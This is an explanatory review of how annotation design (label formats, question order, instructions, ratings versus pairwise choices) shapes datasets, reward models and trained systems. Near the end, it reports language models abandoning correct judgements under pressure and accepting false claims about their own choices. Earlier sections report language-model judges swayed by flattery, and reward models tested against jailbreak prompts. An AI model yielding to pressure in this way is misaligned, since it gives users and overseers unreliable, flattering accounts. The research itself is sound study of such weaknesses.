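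The article's title emphasises robustness, but the evidence for it is mixed. Peterson and colleagues altered each pixel slightly in whichever direction increased the classifier's error. After one such step, soft labels gave higher accuracy than single labels for five of the eight classifiers, lower for two and the same for one. The largest gain was from 17 to 29 per cent. Cross-entropy was lower with soft labels for all eight, often by about half, because the classifiers were less confident in their errors. But when the researchers repeated the alteration over many steps, as a determined attacker could, accuracy dropped to 0 per cent with single labels and 1 per cent with soft labels.

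CIFAR-10H compares two ways of using one set of answers, so it can't show whether asking raters to choose a label teaches a classifier more than asking them to check a single label. Testing that would require raters to check each of the ten labels separately on the same pictures. The shares of raters accepting each label would not have to add up to one, since most people might accept both "cat" and "dog" for the same blurry picture, and a classifier trained on those shares might behave differently.

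### ImageNet's labels in 2026

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) say in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that most researchers still use the original labels. The team relabelled the whole validation set and judged about 12 per cent of the original labels incorrect. A third of the pictures needed more than one label, and 3.8 per cent contained nothing from any ImageNet class. The team also observes that when a picture contains several objects, its original label usually depends on the search query and often doesn't name the most prominent object.

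Volkov and colleagues trained seven raters themselves and showed them related classes in groups, so that they would know which labels were most easily confused with the one under review. Each picture came with 20 suggestions from a classifier, and raters could discuss hard cases and revise the definitions of classes. The first instructions told them to label every visible object. Some objects were only a few dozen pixels across, so the labels depended on how hard each rater looked. The team then switched to labelling objects that stand out at first viewing. Changing the instructions changed the labels, even with trained raters and all the classes available. The raters were all European and not wildlife experts, and the classifier's suggestions may have influenced them.

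Correcting the labels affected some kinds of model more than others. In an earlier stage of this project, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used new labels for 625 classes, or 31,250 pictures. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, scored 90.1 per cent on the old labels and 90.0 on the new ones. GPT-4o, a 2024 language model that also accepts pictures, rose from 76.4 to 82.4 per cent, and the largest gain for any model was 10.8 points. Some of these gains come from the scoring, which counts any answer as correct for the 4.3 per cent of pictures with no valid label.

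A narrower comparison avoids that problem. For 1,894 pictures, the new raters gave a single label that differed from the official one. EVA-02 matched the new label on 26.8 per cent of these pictures and GPT-4o on 38.3 per cent, although EVA-02 was far more accurate overall. This would be expected if EVA-02 had learned some of the labels' errors along with the categories when it was trained on ImageNet. The evidence isn't conclusive, because these pictures are unusual and the raters had seen a model's suggestions.

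Those suggestions can change people's minds. Kisel and colleagues selected pictures where GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels and showed them to raters again, with the competing labels but not their sources. Raters replaced their label with GPT-4o's or added it in about half of the cases, and kept their own in the other half. Seeing a plausible alternative evidently still influences raters after careful relabelling, although the researchers had chosen pictures where this was especially likely.

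Errors in the original labels have also spread to newer tests. ImageNet-Hard is a collection of difficult pictures, about half of them from ImageNet. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) traced 5,646 of them back to the validation set and looked up the answers from Beyer and colleagues' raters. For 39 per cent of these pictures, the raters had accepted none of the proposed labels, compared with 6 per cent of the whole validation set. Yet for 93 per cent of them, only the original label counts as correct in ImageNet-Hard. A classifier that gives a better answer for such a picture is marked wrong, which makes the picture look hard.

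## Do models differ when the same texts are labelled through different questions?

The ImageNet studies compared labels that different people had given at different times, so the question was never the only thing that changed. Kern and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning raters to five versions of one task and training separate models on the labels from each. They use the term "annotation sensitivity" for the effect of data collection methods on labels and the models trained on them.

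### Five versions of one task

Raters judged whether each of 3,000 tweets contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. The researchers deliberately chose many difficult tweets, and earlier raters had disagreed on 64 per cent of the sample. The task version can more easily change how raters label borderline tweets, so its effects are probably larger here than in a random sample.

In late 2022, 917 people in the United States labelled up to 50 tweets each through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. Three people labelled each tweet in each version of the task.

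| Version | What raters did | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | Ticked one label, both or neither | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Tweet by tweet, hate speech first | Judged hate speech on one screen and offensive language on the next | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Tweet by tweet, offensive language first | The same two screens in reverse order | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Two passes, hate speech first | Judged every tweet for hate speech, then every tweet again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
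| Two passes, offensive language first | The same two passes in reverse order | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Raters applied the hate speech label a quarter more often in the version with the highest share of such labels than in the one with the lowest. The one-screen version produced the fewest labels of both kinds, and Kern and colleagues suspect that it is the most common in practice because it needs the fewest clicks.

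They offer two explanations for the low figures when both labels appeared on one screen, but can't distinguish between them. Raters may have ticked one box and moved on, even if both labels applied. Seeing the labels together may also have made raters exaggerate the difference between hate speech and offensive language. The instructions could have encouraged this, because they defined offensive language as language that "does not meet the requirements of hate speech" and then gave an example of a tweet containing both. Raters who saw both boxes at once were perhaps more likely to apply the definition strictly.

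The hate speech button always came first on the single screen. Kern and colleagues say they should have added a sixth version with the buttons reversed, which would have shown whether the order mattered.

In the two-pass versions, raters applied each label less often when they judged it in the second pass. The difference was 4.6 percentage points for offensive language and 1.7 for hate speech. Kern and colleagues suggest that raters were tired or bored by then, but did not test this.

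### Five sets of models

Kern and colleagues used BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters that had already been trained on other English text. They trained it further on 2,250 of the tweets and kept the other 750 for testing. They repeated the training ten times for each version and each label, with different random seeds, and averaged the scores. They also kept all three raters' answers instead of taking the majority answer. Since raters often disagreed about the same tweet, no model could have matched every test label.

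The next table shows how well the models predicted test labels pooled from all five versions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of "yes" labels and the share of "no" labels that the model predicts correctly. ROC-AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "yes" than to a randomly chosen "no". Guessing would give 0.5 on either measure.

| Version used for training | Offensive language, balanced accuracy | Offensive language, ROC-AUC | Hate speech, balanced accuracy | Hate speech, ROC-AUC |
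|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 0.772 | 0.846 | 0.690 | 0.806 |
| Tweet by tweet, hate speech first | 0.792 | 0.866 | 0.704 | 0.803 |
| Tweet by tweet, offensive language first | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.681 | 0.800 |
| Two passes, hate speech first | 0.797 | 0.857 | 0.701 | 0.801 |
| Two passes, offensive language first | 0.794 | 0.863 | 0.696 | 0.794 |

For offensive language, the one-screen models came last on both measures, although the differences in ROC-AUC were small. The two measures can diverge because balanced accuracy depends on the cutoff score for calling a tweet offensive. If two models ranked the tweets identically but the second gave every tweet a slightly lower score, their ROC-AUC would be the same, but the second would label fewer tweets offensive and its balanced accuracy could differ. The one-screen raters used the "offensive" label least, so a model trained on their answers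 might well use it less often too. That can't fully explain the result, because the one-screen models also ranked the tweets slightly less well.

For hate speech, the ranking is different. The one-screen models have the highest ROC-AUC, and the models trained on the tweet-by-tweet version that asked about offensive language first have the lowest balanced accuracy. Kern and colleagues conclude that no version was clearly better than the others.

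These differences of one to three points are also hard to attribute entirely to the task version. The ten seeds show how much results vary when training is repeated on the same labels, but not how much they would vary with new raters, and each version had only about 180 raters. Running one version twice, with separate groups of raters, would show how much the resulting models differ when the task is identical.

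### Testing models on labels from other versions

Kern and colleagues also tested the models from each version on the labels from every version separately. For offensive language, the one-screen models did worst on every set of test labels, including those from other one-screen raters. If models had learned a different idea of offensive language from each version, they should have done best on labels from the version they were trained on, but they did not.

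This is evidence against each version producing a distinct concept that a model could learn. However, the test could easily have missed a modest difference. The share of tweets labelled offensive varied by at most 7.4 points between versions, so models could gain only a small advantage from being tested on the version they were trained on, and they were wrong about a fifth of the time. Disagreement among raters within the same version could have hidden an advantage of a point or two.

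The models' predictions differed even though there was no home advantage. Kern and colleagues compared the predictions using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For offensive language, models trained on the four versions with separate questions agreed with one another at 0.861 to 0.901, but with the one-screen model at only 0.679 to 0.754. All the models had the same architecture, training settings and tweets, so this gap is the clearest sign in the study that the form of a question can affect what a model learns. For hate speech, agreement was between 0.751 and 0.839, and the one-screen predictions did not stand out.

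Scores also depended on which labels were used for testing. Models predicting offensive language scored below average on the one-screen labels, whereas models predicting hate speech scored highest on them. Some raters may have ticked only the first suitable box and so skipped "offensive language" more or less haphazardly, which would make those labels harder to predict. Hate speech came first, so this shortcut would have affected it less. But the shortcut doesn't explain why hate speech labels were also least common on the single screen.

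Most developers collect their training and test labels with the same task version, so they would see only one of these scores. They could not tell from it whether their model was weak or the test labels were hard to predict.

### The order of questions and tweets

In an earlier experiment by largely the same team, the order of the two questions made a larger difference to the share of hate speech labels. The slides for *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022) describe how 1,007 raters labelled the same 20 tweets. Some picked the best label from "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither". Others answered yes-or-no questions and saw the second only if they gave a particular answer to the first. Kern and colleagues report the resulting shares.

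| Version | Hate speech | Offensive language | Either label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question with three options | 41.3% | 40.0% | 81.3% |
| Hate speech first, then offensive language if the answer was no | 46.6% | 35.4% | 82.0% |
| Offensive language first, then hate speech if the answer was yes | 39.3% | 33.8% | 73.1% |

The last column is the sum of the other two. In the third version, raters could say "hate speech" only after saying yes to "offensive language", so the 33.8 per cent must refer to tweets they called offensive but not hateful.

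The two orders differ by 7.3 points for hate speech, but order may not be the only cause. A rater who wanted to finish quickly could skip the second question by saying yes when hate speech came first, or no when offensive language came first. Consistent with this, hate speech was most common where "yes" skipped the second question, and more tweets received neither label where "no" did. Survey researchers have found that respondents sometimes give false answers to avoid further questions. Raters may also have answered honestly and lost the chance to say more. For instance, if offensive language came first, a rater who thought a tweet was hateful but didn't consider its language offensive would not have been asked about hate speech.

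In the later experiment, raters in the tweet-by-tweet versions always answered both questions, so neither answer saved them any work. Reversing the order of the questions changed the share of hate speech labels by only 1.4 percentage points. The two experiments used different tweets, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that skipping questions caused much of the earlier difference.

The order of the tweets also mattered. Eckman and colleagues found that raters labelled a middle group of tweets as hate speech 51 per cent of the time after seeing less hateful ones, but 33 per cent of the time after seeing more hateful ones. This is a contrast effect, in which people judge an item against those they saw before it. The 18-point difference is larger than any that came from rearranging the questions, but it is based on part of a set of only 20 tweets.

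The order is often less extreme in ordinary labelling work. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) went back to the 3,000 tweets, which the researchers had randomly ordered within batches of 50. Raters were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to label the fiftieth tweet as hate speech than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to label it as offensive.

The cause is unclear. Fatigue would explain a decline, but the decline was statistically significant in only five of the ten combinations of version and label. Raters who judged hate speech in their second pass became steadily less likely to use that label, while those who judged offensive language second barely changed.

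The evidence for any decline is also weaker than it looks. All 15 raters of a batch saw its tweets in the same order, so each tweet appeared in only one position. Some of the decline could have occurred because the more offensive tweets happened to be near the start. The published standard errors also appear to treat all 44,550 labels as independent, although the 15 labels for each tweet share its position and content. That would make the decline seem more certain than it is.

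Beck and colleagues recommend random order until researchers understand the causes better. That conflicts with active learning, in which a model selects the items that would be most useful to label next. If the model selected a run of very hateful tweets, raters might judge milder tweets that followed more leniently, and the model would then learn from those labels.

### Changing the instructions

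All the raters in Kern and colleagues' experiment read the same definitions and example tweets, but the layout and order of the questions varied. The experiment therefore shows that the form of a question matters, but does not test whether different words for the categories would change a model. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label the same tweets. They also kept the wording constant, and they trained no classifiers on the labels.

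There is evidence that different wording can at least change the labels. *Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck's doctoral thesis (2025), describes 2019 work by Sap and colleagues on models that rated statements in African American English as more toxic than others. Raters labelled fewer statements as toxic when the researchers told them to consider the writer's dialect and racial or ethnic background. A model trained on the new labels would presumably flag fewer statements too, but measuring that would require training models on both sets of labels.

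Instructions also matter when there is a correct answer. For *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) asked 864 raters to outline surgical instruments in frames from videos of keyhole surgery. Of these, 156 worked for four professional labelling companies and 708 worked through Mechanical Turk. They produced 14,040 labelled images from 234 frames, using one of three sets of instructions:

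| Instructions | Length |
|---|---|
| Minimal text | 7 slides, 168 words |
| Extended text, with counterexamples and unusual cases | 10 slides, 446 words |
| Extended text with pictures | 16 slides, 961 words |

The researchers compared each outline with a high-quality reference and counted a severe error when a rater's outline had no overlap with an instrument, usually because the rater had missed it. Extending the text made almost no difference, with the median provider making 0.4 per cent more severe errors. Adding pictures then reduced severe errors for all five providers, by 13.6 to 52.3 per cent. The odds of a severe error with pictures were 0.37 times the odds with minimal text (95 per cent credible interval 0.28 to 0.50).

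Once raters had found an instrument, the pictures did not significantly improve their outlines. Most of the benefit came in difficult frames, such as those with poor lighting or crossing instruments. The pictures therefore seem to have helped raters recognise what counted as an instrument more than outline it.

The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the pictures, because the illustrated instructions also contained more than twice as many words as the extended text. The pictures are still the more likely explanation, since the earlier addition of 278 words had brought no improvement. The three sets of instructions were also tested one after another, not simultaneously, although each round used new raters.

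Good instructions did not make up for differences between groups of raters. With the same instructions, professionals' odds of making a severe error were 0.09 times those of Mechanical Turk workers. The two groups used different drawing tools, which may explain some of the difference.

Rädsch and colleagues did not train models on the outlines, so the effect on a trained model is unknown. But outlines that miss fewer instruments are clearly better training data, whereas the tweets had no reference labels to judge the versions against.

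The instructions can also be hard to find later. Rädsch and colleagues found that 76 per cent of recent competitions registered with the main society for medical image computing had not published their labelling instructions, even though the society asks for them in its reporting guideline.

### Patterns copied from instruction examples

Examples in instructions can lead people to repeat the examples' word patterns, which is easiest to see when people write training items instead of labelling them. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 datasets that test how well models understand language. Crowdworkers had written many of the questions after reading instructions with a few examples. For each dataset, the researchers found the most common word pattern in the examples and counted how often it appeared in the data. Four of the datasets show how much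 this varied.

| Collection | Pattern | Share of instruction examples | Share of test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO, event duration | "How long…" | 100% | 87.6% |
| DROP | "How many…" followed by field goals, yards, points or touchdowns | 70% | 62.5% |
| Quoref | "What is the name…" and close variants | 36.4% | 60% |
| HybridQA | "Which is…" and similar openings | 29.4% | 15.1% |

Averaged over the collections, the dominant pattern appeared in 72.7 per cent of the examples and about 60 per cent of the data.

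Parmar and colleagues tested whether people would have asked "How long…" even without seeing examples, because it is the natural way to ask about duration. They collected new questions for MC-TACO and Quoref without showing any examples, and the dominant patterns became substantially less common. This is good evidence that people had copied them.

The researchers then trained models for seven of the collections using only questions that followed the dominant pattern. The models did worse on other questions. On DROP, the F1 score was 75.7 on questions with the pattern and 31.8 on those without it. F1 ranges from 0 to 100 and is higher when the model's answer shares more words with the correct one. On the six other collections, the average score on questions without the pattern was about 16 per cent lower for a smaller model, T5-base, and about 8 per cent lower for the larger T5-large.

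This is an artificial case, since developers would normally train on all the questions they had collected. When Parmar and colleagues did so, the DROP model scored 78.9 on questions without the pattern, slightly higher than on those with it. T5-base still did worse on questions without the pattern in all six of its collections, but T5-large did better on them in three of the six. Some of the remaining gap may arise because questions that depart from the usual pattern are harder to answer.

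Instruction examples change the items themselves, so their effect here isn't strictly a wording effect. But the test questions came from the same instructions, so a model could score well by handling one kind of question and still do poorly on the wider task. Parmar and colleagues suggest keeping a growing pool of varied examples and showing each person a different random sample, so that any who copy them don't all copy the same pattern.

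## Does choosing the better answer teach a language model the same as rating each answer?

A language model usually has no single correct answer to learn, so developers rely on a reward model trained on either ratings or pairwise preferences. These two kinds of judgement need different training rules and can rank the same answers differently.

### From a judgement to a score

Suppose a language model writes two answers to a question about coffee stains, and a rater gives answer A a 6 and answer B a 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, trained one reward model on ratings like these and another on choices. They first converted each rating to a number between 0 and 1. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 6 would turn A's rating into 0.83 and B's into 0.67. A reward model can output any number as its score, so the program uses the sigmoid function,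 σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), to bring the score into the same range. It then calculates the squared error:

loss = (σ(score) − converted rating)²

The error is zero when A's score is 1.61 and B's is 0.69. Each answer has its own target, so the reward model could learn from A's rating even without B.

Now suppose the rater says only that A is better. The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It is Luce's choice rule for two options, with e^score as the strength of each answer. If r stands for an answer's score, the probability that a rater chooses A over B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), and training reduces this loss:

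loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

| Score of the chosen answer minus score of the rejected one | Predicted probability of the choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 1 and 0 fit the choice as well as 101 and 100. A rater who finds A slightly better records the same choice as one who finds it far better, and in both cases the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Conflicting choices limit the gap. If seven out of ten raters choose A, the loss is lowest when the gap is 0.85, the natural logarithm of 7/3. The gap therefore reflects how consistently raters choose one answer, which may be a poor guide to how strongly they prefer it.

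The two rules also treat ties differently. If both answers get a 5, the squared error pulls both scores towards 0.69, so the reward model learns to score the answers equally. Bansal and colleagues let raters answer "equal" when choosing, but left those pairs out of training because the loss above needs a winner. Developers can keep such pairs by counting each tie as half a choice for A and half for B, which makes the loss lowest when the two scores are equal. Without tied pairs, nothing in the data stops the reward model from scoring two equally good answers very differently.

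### The case for choices

Choosing the better of two answers is often easier than rating each one. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a Shakespearean-style poem about roses and a lake. A rater may not know whether it deserves a 4 or a 6, but may easily say which of two such poems is better.

Choices also don't require raters to use a scale in the same way. Suppose a strict rater would give A a 4 and B a 3, while a lenient one would give them 7 and 6. Both prefer A. But if the strict rater sees only A and the lenient one sees only B, the ratings are 4 and 6, and the reward model learns that B is better. Asking each rater to choose between A and B avoids this. In practice, Bansal and colleagues found that one person's ratings differed from the rounded average of three others' by 1.08 points on average. About 80 per cent of the answers had ratings above 4, so a difference of one point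 could easily reverse the order of two answers.

A developer who wants ratings can reduce this problem by having the same person rate both answers, or by adjusting for each rater's average rating. Comparing every pair of answers takes more work as the number of answers grows. Five answers to one question need five ratings but form ten pairs.

### When ratings and choices disagree

Bansal and colleagues compared the two methods using answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023. People and a language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, rated single answers and separately chose between pairs of them. The researchers then checked whether the higher-rated answer in each pair was also the one chosen.

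| Ratings and choices compared | People, 500 comparisons | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 42,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| One method gave "equal", the other a winner | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The human ratings and choices disagreed on 59.4 per cent of the comparisons. The article's introduction gives 58 per cent for people and 59.4 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, but its detailed results show the reverse.

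Most of these disagreements involved a tie. Two answers can easily both get a 5 even if a rater who sees them together prefers one. People chose a winner in about two thirds of the pairs that had equal ratings. Reversals, where the two methods favour different answers, are more serious for training because the methods would push the scores in opposite directions. They made up a seventh of all human comparisons, and about a third of those in which both methods produced a winner.

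Some of this disagreement would probably have appeared even if the question had stayed the same. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority choice of three others and found 62.7 per cent agreement, counting a pair as half a match if only one side said "equal". Scored the same way, agreement between the ratings and the choices is 63.1 per cent. Changing the question therefore changed the results about as much as changing the rater did. The comparison is rough because the two figures may combine raters differently, but it suggests that the 59.4 per cent figure greatly overstates the effect of the question.

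Bansal and colleagues found that people disagreed more about the pairs where ratings and choices conflicted, and that the answers in those pairs were closer in quality. They suggest that when two answers are close, people give one quality, such as accuracy, more weight than the others. In one of their examples, people choosing between two answers preferred the dense one and found the other dull, while people rating the answers marked the dense one down for its density. If the method regularly changes which qualities people value, collecting more labels will not make the two rankings agree.

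### Judging the trained systems

The researchers then tested whether ratings and comparisons produced different systems. There were too few human labels to train on, so both reward models used only labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which supplied 24,600 ratings and 46,500 comparisons. It labelled nearly half of the pairs equal, and without these there would be about as many comparisons as ratings.

For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 answers, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People then compared the selected answers with those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, either by choosing the better one or by rating each. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the selected answers beat DaVinci-003's than a randomly picked Alpaca answer did.

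| Reward model's training data | Gain when people chose | Gain when people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Choices | 11.2 | 4.3 |

When people chose the better answer, those selected by the choice-trained model won 45.1 per cent of the time, compared with 33.9 per cent for random answers. The choice-trained model's advantage over the rating-trained one disappeared when people rated each answer instead.

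Bansal and colleagues conclude that each method of judging favours the system trained with it. Their evidence is lopsided, because the choice-trained system led by 5.9 points on choices but trailed by only 0.7 on ratings, and the 0.7-point gap could easily be chance. The rating-trained system gained about as much under either method, so the lopsided result can't be explained just by ratings producing more ties and making improvements harder to detect. The choice-trained system may have selected answers with a quality that appeals to people mainly when they compare answers side by side.

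The loss function alone doesn't seem to explain the difference either, because the same inconsistency appeared when the researchers turned the ratings into choices before training. But the results come from a small 2023 model and AI-generated training data. They show that people can reach different conclusions about which system is better depending on how they judge the systems. They don't establish whether reward models trained on human ratings would differ in the same way from those trained on human choices.

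### Irrelevant features in side-by-side judgements

One possible reason for the difference is that comparing answers draws attention to features that shouldn't matter. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, using four language models as judges instead of people. They first recorded which of two answers each judge preferred. A language model then made the losing answer more assertive, wordier or more flattering, in a rewrite intended to leave its quality unchanged, and the judges assessed the pair again.

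The rewriting reversed the preference about 35 per cent of the time when judges compared the answers, but only 9 per cent of the time when they scored each answer separately. The pattern was similar for all three kinds of rewriting and for both small and large judges.

A second test used prompts with formatting instructions that a program could check, and answers that followed all of them. The judges were supposed to consider only those instructions, so the original and rewritten answers should have tied. The judges gave both answers the same score in 85 to 93 per cent of cases when rating them separately, but declared a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent of direct comparisons, even though "tie" was an option.

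This is a weakness of choices, because the judges picked winners on grounds they were told to ignore. Tripathi and colleagues conclude that separate scores reflect quality better. But scores can also stay steady because the scale is coarse. A judge that gives both versions a 5 hasn't been misled by a flattering phrase, but it might also have missed a small real improvement. The rewriting in the first test may also have improved some answers, and there was no independent measure of quality to rule this out.

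The result may not hold for human raters, who could react differently to assertiveness or flattery than language models do. The judges also came from model families released in 2024. The result applies most directly to developers who use language models to label training data, as Bansal and colleagues did. If these developers collect only choices, they may teach the reward model to prefer a confident tone.

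### Combining raters who want different things

A reward model trained on everyone's choices could rank answers differently from one trained on everyone's ratings, even if every rater's choices matched their own ratings perfectly. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain this through "hidden context", which is anything that affects raters' judgements but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is.

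A hypothetical chatbot advises students on applying to university. Most users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. For the others, the information could determine whether they can afford to go. Suppose 80 per cent of users rate an answer that omits the grant 6 and one that mentions it 5, while the other 20 per cent rate the answer that omits it 2 and the one that mentions it 7. The answer that mentions the grant has the higher average, 5.4 against 5.2, but 80 per cent of users would choose the other. A reward model trained on choices would therefore score the answer that omits the grant higher, while one trained on ratings would score the answer that mentions it higher.

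With only two answers, training on choices follows the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with more answers, it ranks them by Borda count, the average share of choices that an answer wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair is equally likely to come up. The resulting order can differ even from the majority's, as in this invented example with three answers.

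| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 60% of raters | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Rating from the other 40% | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Average rating | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Average share of choices won | 60% | 70% | 20% |

Of three answers, A, B and C, A has the highest average rating, and 60 per cent of raters prefer it to either of the others. But a reward model trained on the choices would put B first, because everyone prefers B to C. Without C in the data, it would put A first. Adding C reverses the order of A and B without any rater changing their view of either, even though the Bradley–Terry model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives.

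Training on choices and training on ratings teach a model the same ranking of answers if raters' opinions vary randomly around the average in the same way for every answer. The rankings are more likely to differ when some answers divide raters and others don't, or when an answer matters greatly to a few people and slightly to everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no procedure can always recover the order of the average ratings from choices alone, even with unlimited data.

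Averaging ratings can still be the wrong rule. It helps the low-income students because their strong feelings count for more, but it would also help a small group with dangerous or extreme preferences. It also assumes that a 7 means the same thing to everyone, and choices were attractive because they avoid that assumption. Developers have to decide whose preferences should count and by how much, and they partly decide this when they choose between asking for ratings and asking for choices.

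### Better in what respect?

The criterion raters are asked to apply can also become hidden context. In HH-RLHF, a widely used set of pairwise preferences published by Anthropic, raters chose the more helpful and honest answer for half of the comparisons and the less harmful one for the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and a third on both halves together, with nothing in the third model's data to show which question the raters had answered.

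They then tested the three on "jailbreaks", prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, the reward model scored a safe answer and a harmful one. The last column shows how often the reward model agreed with raters about which answer to an ordinary question was more helpful.

| Criterion in the training data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
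|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, mixed together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on harmlessness was no better than chance at recognising a helpful answer. The mixed model learned a compromise between the two criteria, which neither group of raters had been using. The two halves of the data contained different comparisons, so the criterion wasn't the only thing that changed, but it clearly had an influence.

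Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. An answer that is helpful but harmful should get a wide range, because raters judged it by conflicting standards. When the researchers used the low end of the range as the score, one version preferred the harmful answer for only 13.4 per cent of the jailbreaks, with little loss in agreement on helpfulness. Recording the criterion used for each choice would be simpler, but the developer would have to know that criterion.

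When raters choose the better of two answers, the developer often doesn't know what they mean by "better". Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, observe that many labelling tasks underspecify the criteria for judging answers, particularly when the raters are experts. The reward model is meant to learn the criteria from the experts' choices. Pairwise preferences are appealing partly because experts may recognise a good answer without being able to list everything that makes it good. But the developer has to work out afterwards which criteria the experts used.

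Hou and colleagues analysed how citations were related to people's choices between AI-written answers to scientific questions. The larger of their two collections contained 12,249 choices by researchers. Raters tended to prefer answers that cited a wider variety of sources but had fewer citations. When an answer's lead in variety grew by one standard deviation, its chance of being chosen rose by 1.8 percentage points, but when its lead in number of citations grew by one standard deviation, that chance fell by 3.5 points. The smaller collection, with 169 choices, showed the same pattern.

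The link between length and raters' choices, however, differed between the two collections. In the smaller one, the same increase in how much longer an answer was than its rival was associated with a 21.4-point higher chance of winning, while the larger one showed no reliable link. Different raters, answers and procedures could explain this, and the analysis can't show that any feature caused the choices. But a developer who treated both collections as data about which answer is "better" would combine choices that seem to reflect different standards. Hou and colleagues recommend giving raters clearer criteria for judging citations.

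A more direct test is to ask two questions about the same pairs of answers. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) showed 100 students an AI-written answer next to one that a real user had posted on a question-and-answer site or discussion forum. The students judged resemblance by choosing the answer that looked more like a real user's, and gave a preference by choosing the one they would prefer to like or endorse.

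A majority of students thought the AI answer looked more human-written in only 6.7 per cent of the 134 pairs, but a majority would have endorsed it in 60.4 per cent. The majority answers to the two questions differed for 56.7 per cent of the pairs. The published percentages imply that in 74 of these, most students found the real answer more human-looking but would have endorsed the AI one, and that the opposite happened in the other two. A reward model trained on answers to the first question would learn to avoid most of these AI answers, while one trained on answers to the second would tend to favour them.

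The students agreed fairly well with one another about which answers to endorse, so careless choosing is unlikely to explain the result. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the layout could explain part of it, because both questions appeared on the same page and students may have tried to give them different answers. Asking each student only one of the questions, chosen at random, would remove this possibility, but a gap of more than fifty points seems too large for the layout to explain entirely.

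The two criteria don't always conflict. When the researchers revised AI answers to remove passages that explained too much, students found the revised answers more human-looking than the real ones in 31.1 per cent of pairs and endorsed them in 67.4 per cent. But a developer who wants natural-sounding answers would miss most of the difference by asking only which answer raters like.

### Swapped choices

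People can fail to notice when someone reverses their choice, which should not happen if their preferences are settled. In a 2005 experiment, psychologists asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly handed them the face they had rejected. The participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and many gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. The psychologists called this choice blindness.

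Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with answers from a language model. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs taken from HH-RLHF. After half of the choices, Wu showed the selected answer on a new page and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading that identified it as the selected one. People failed to report 91 per cent of the 200 swaps.

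The reasons people gave make this result less alarming. In 34.5 per cent of the swaps, the explanation matched the answer the person had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. In 35.5 per cent, it was too vague to match either. Only 21 per cent of the explanations clearly supported the answer the person had not chosen. Language models sorted the explanations into these groups, with some manual checking, so the exact shares are uncertain.

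People could also miss a swap because they had forgotten the text. The page had no A or B label and didn't show the two answers together, and most people have little reason to memorise an unfamiliar paragraph about Lucifer or Columbus. They might still choose the same answer if they saw the pair again, but Wu did not test this. The experiment is good evidence that written reasons are a weak check on a recorded choice, but much weaker evidence that the choice was arbitrary.

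Replacing people with language models doesn't remove the problem. Wu told 15 models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, but their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When only the choice remained, one model's acceptance of the false claim rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. When Wu reported the choice correctly but explicitly pressed 13 models to reconsider it, the median model gave in 91.4 per cent of the time.

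Wu then measured how much reversed labels would harm a reward model. Wu reversed the labels on a random share of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, rather than using labels from the people in the experiment. Reversing 10 per cent lowered the smaller reward model's accuracy on unaltered test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30 per cent lowered it by 4.5. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster, falling by half when Wu reversed 16 per cent of the labels for the smaller model and 33 per cent for the larger.

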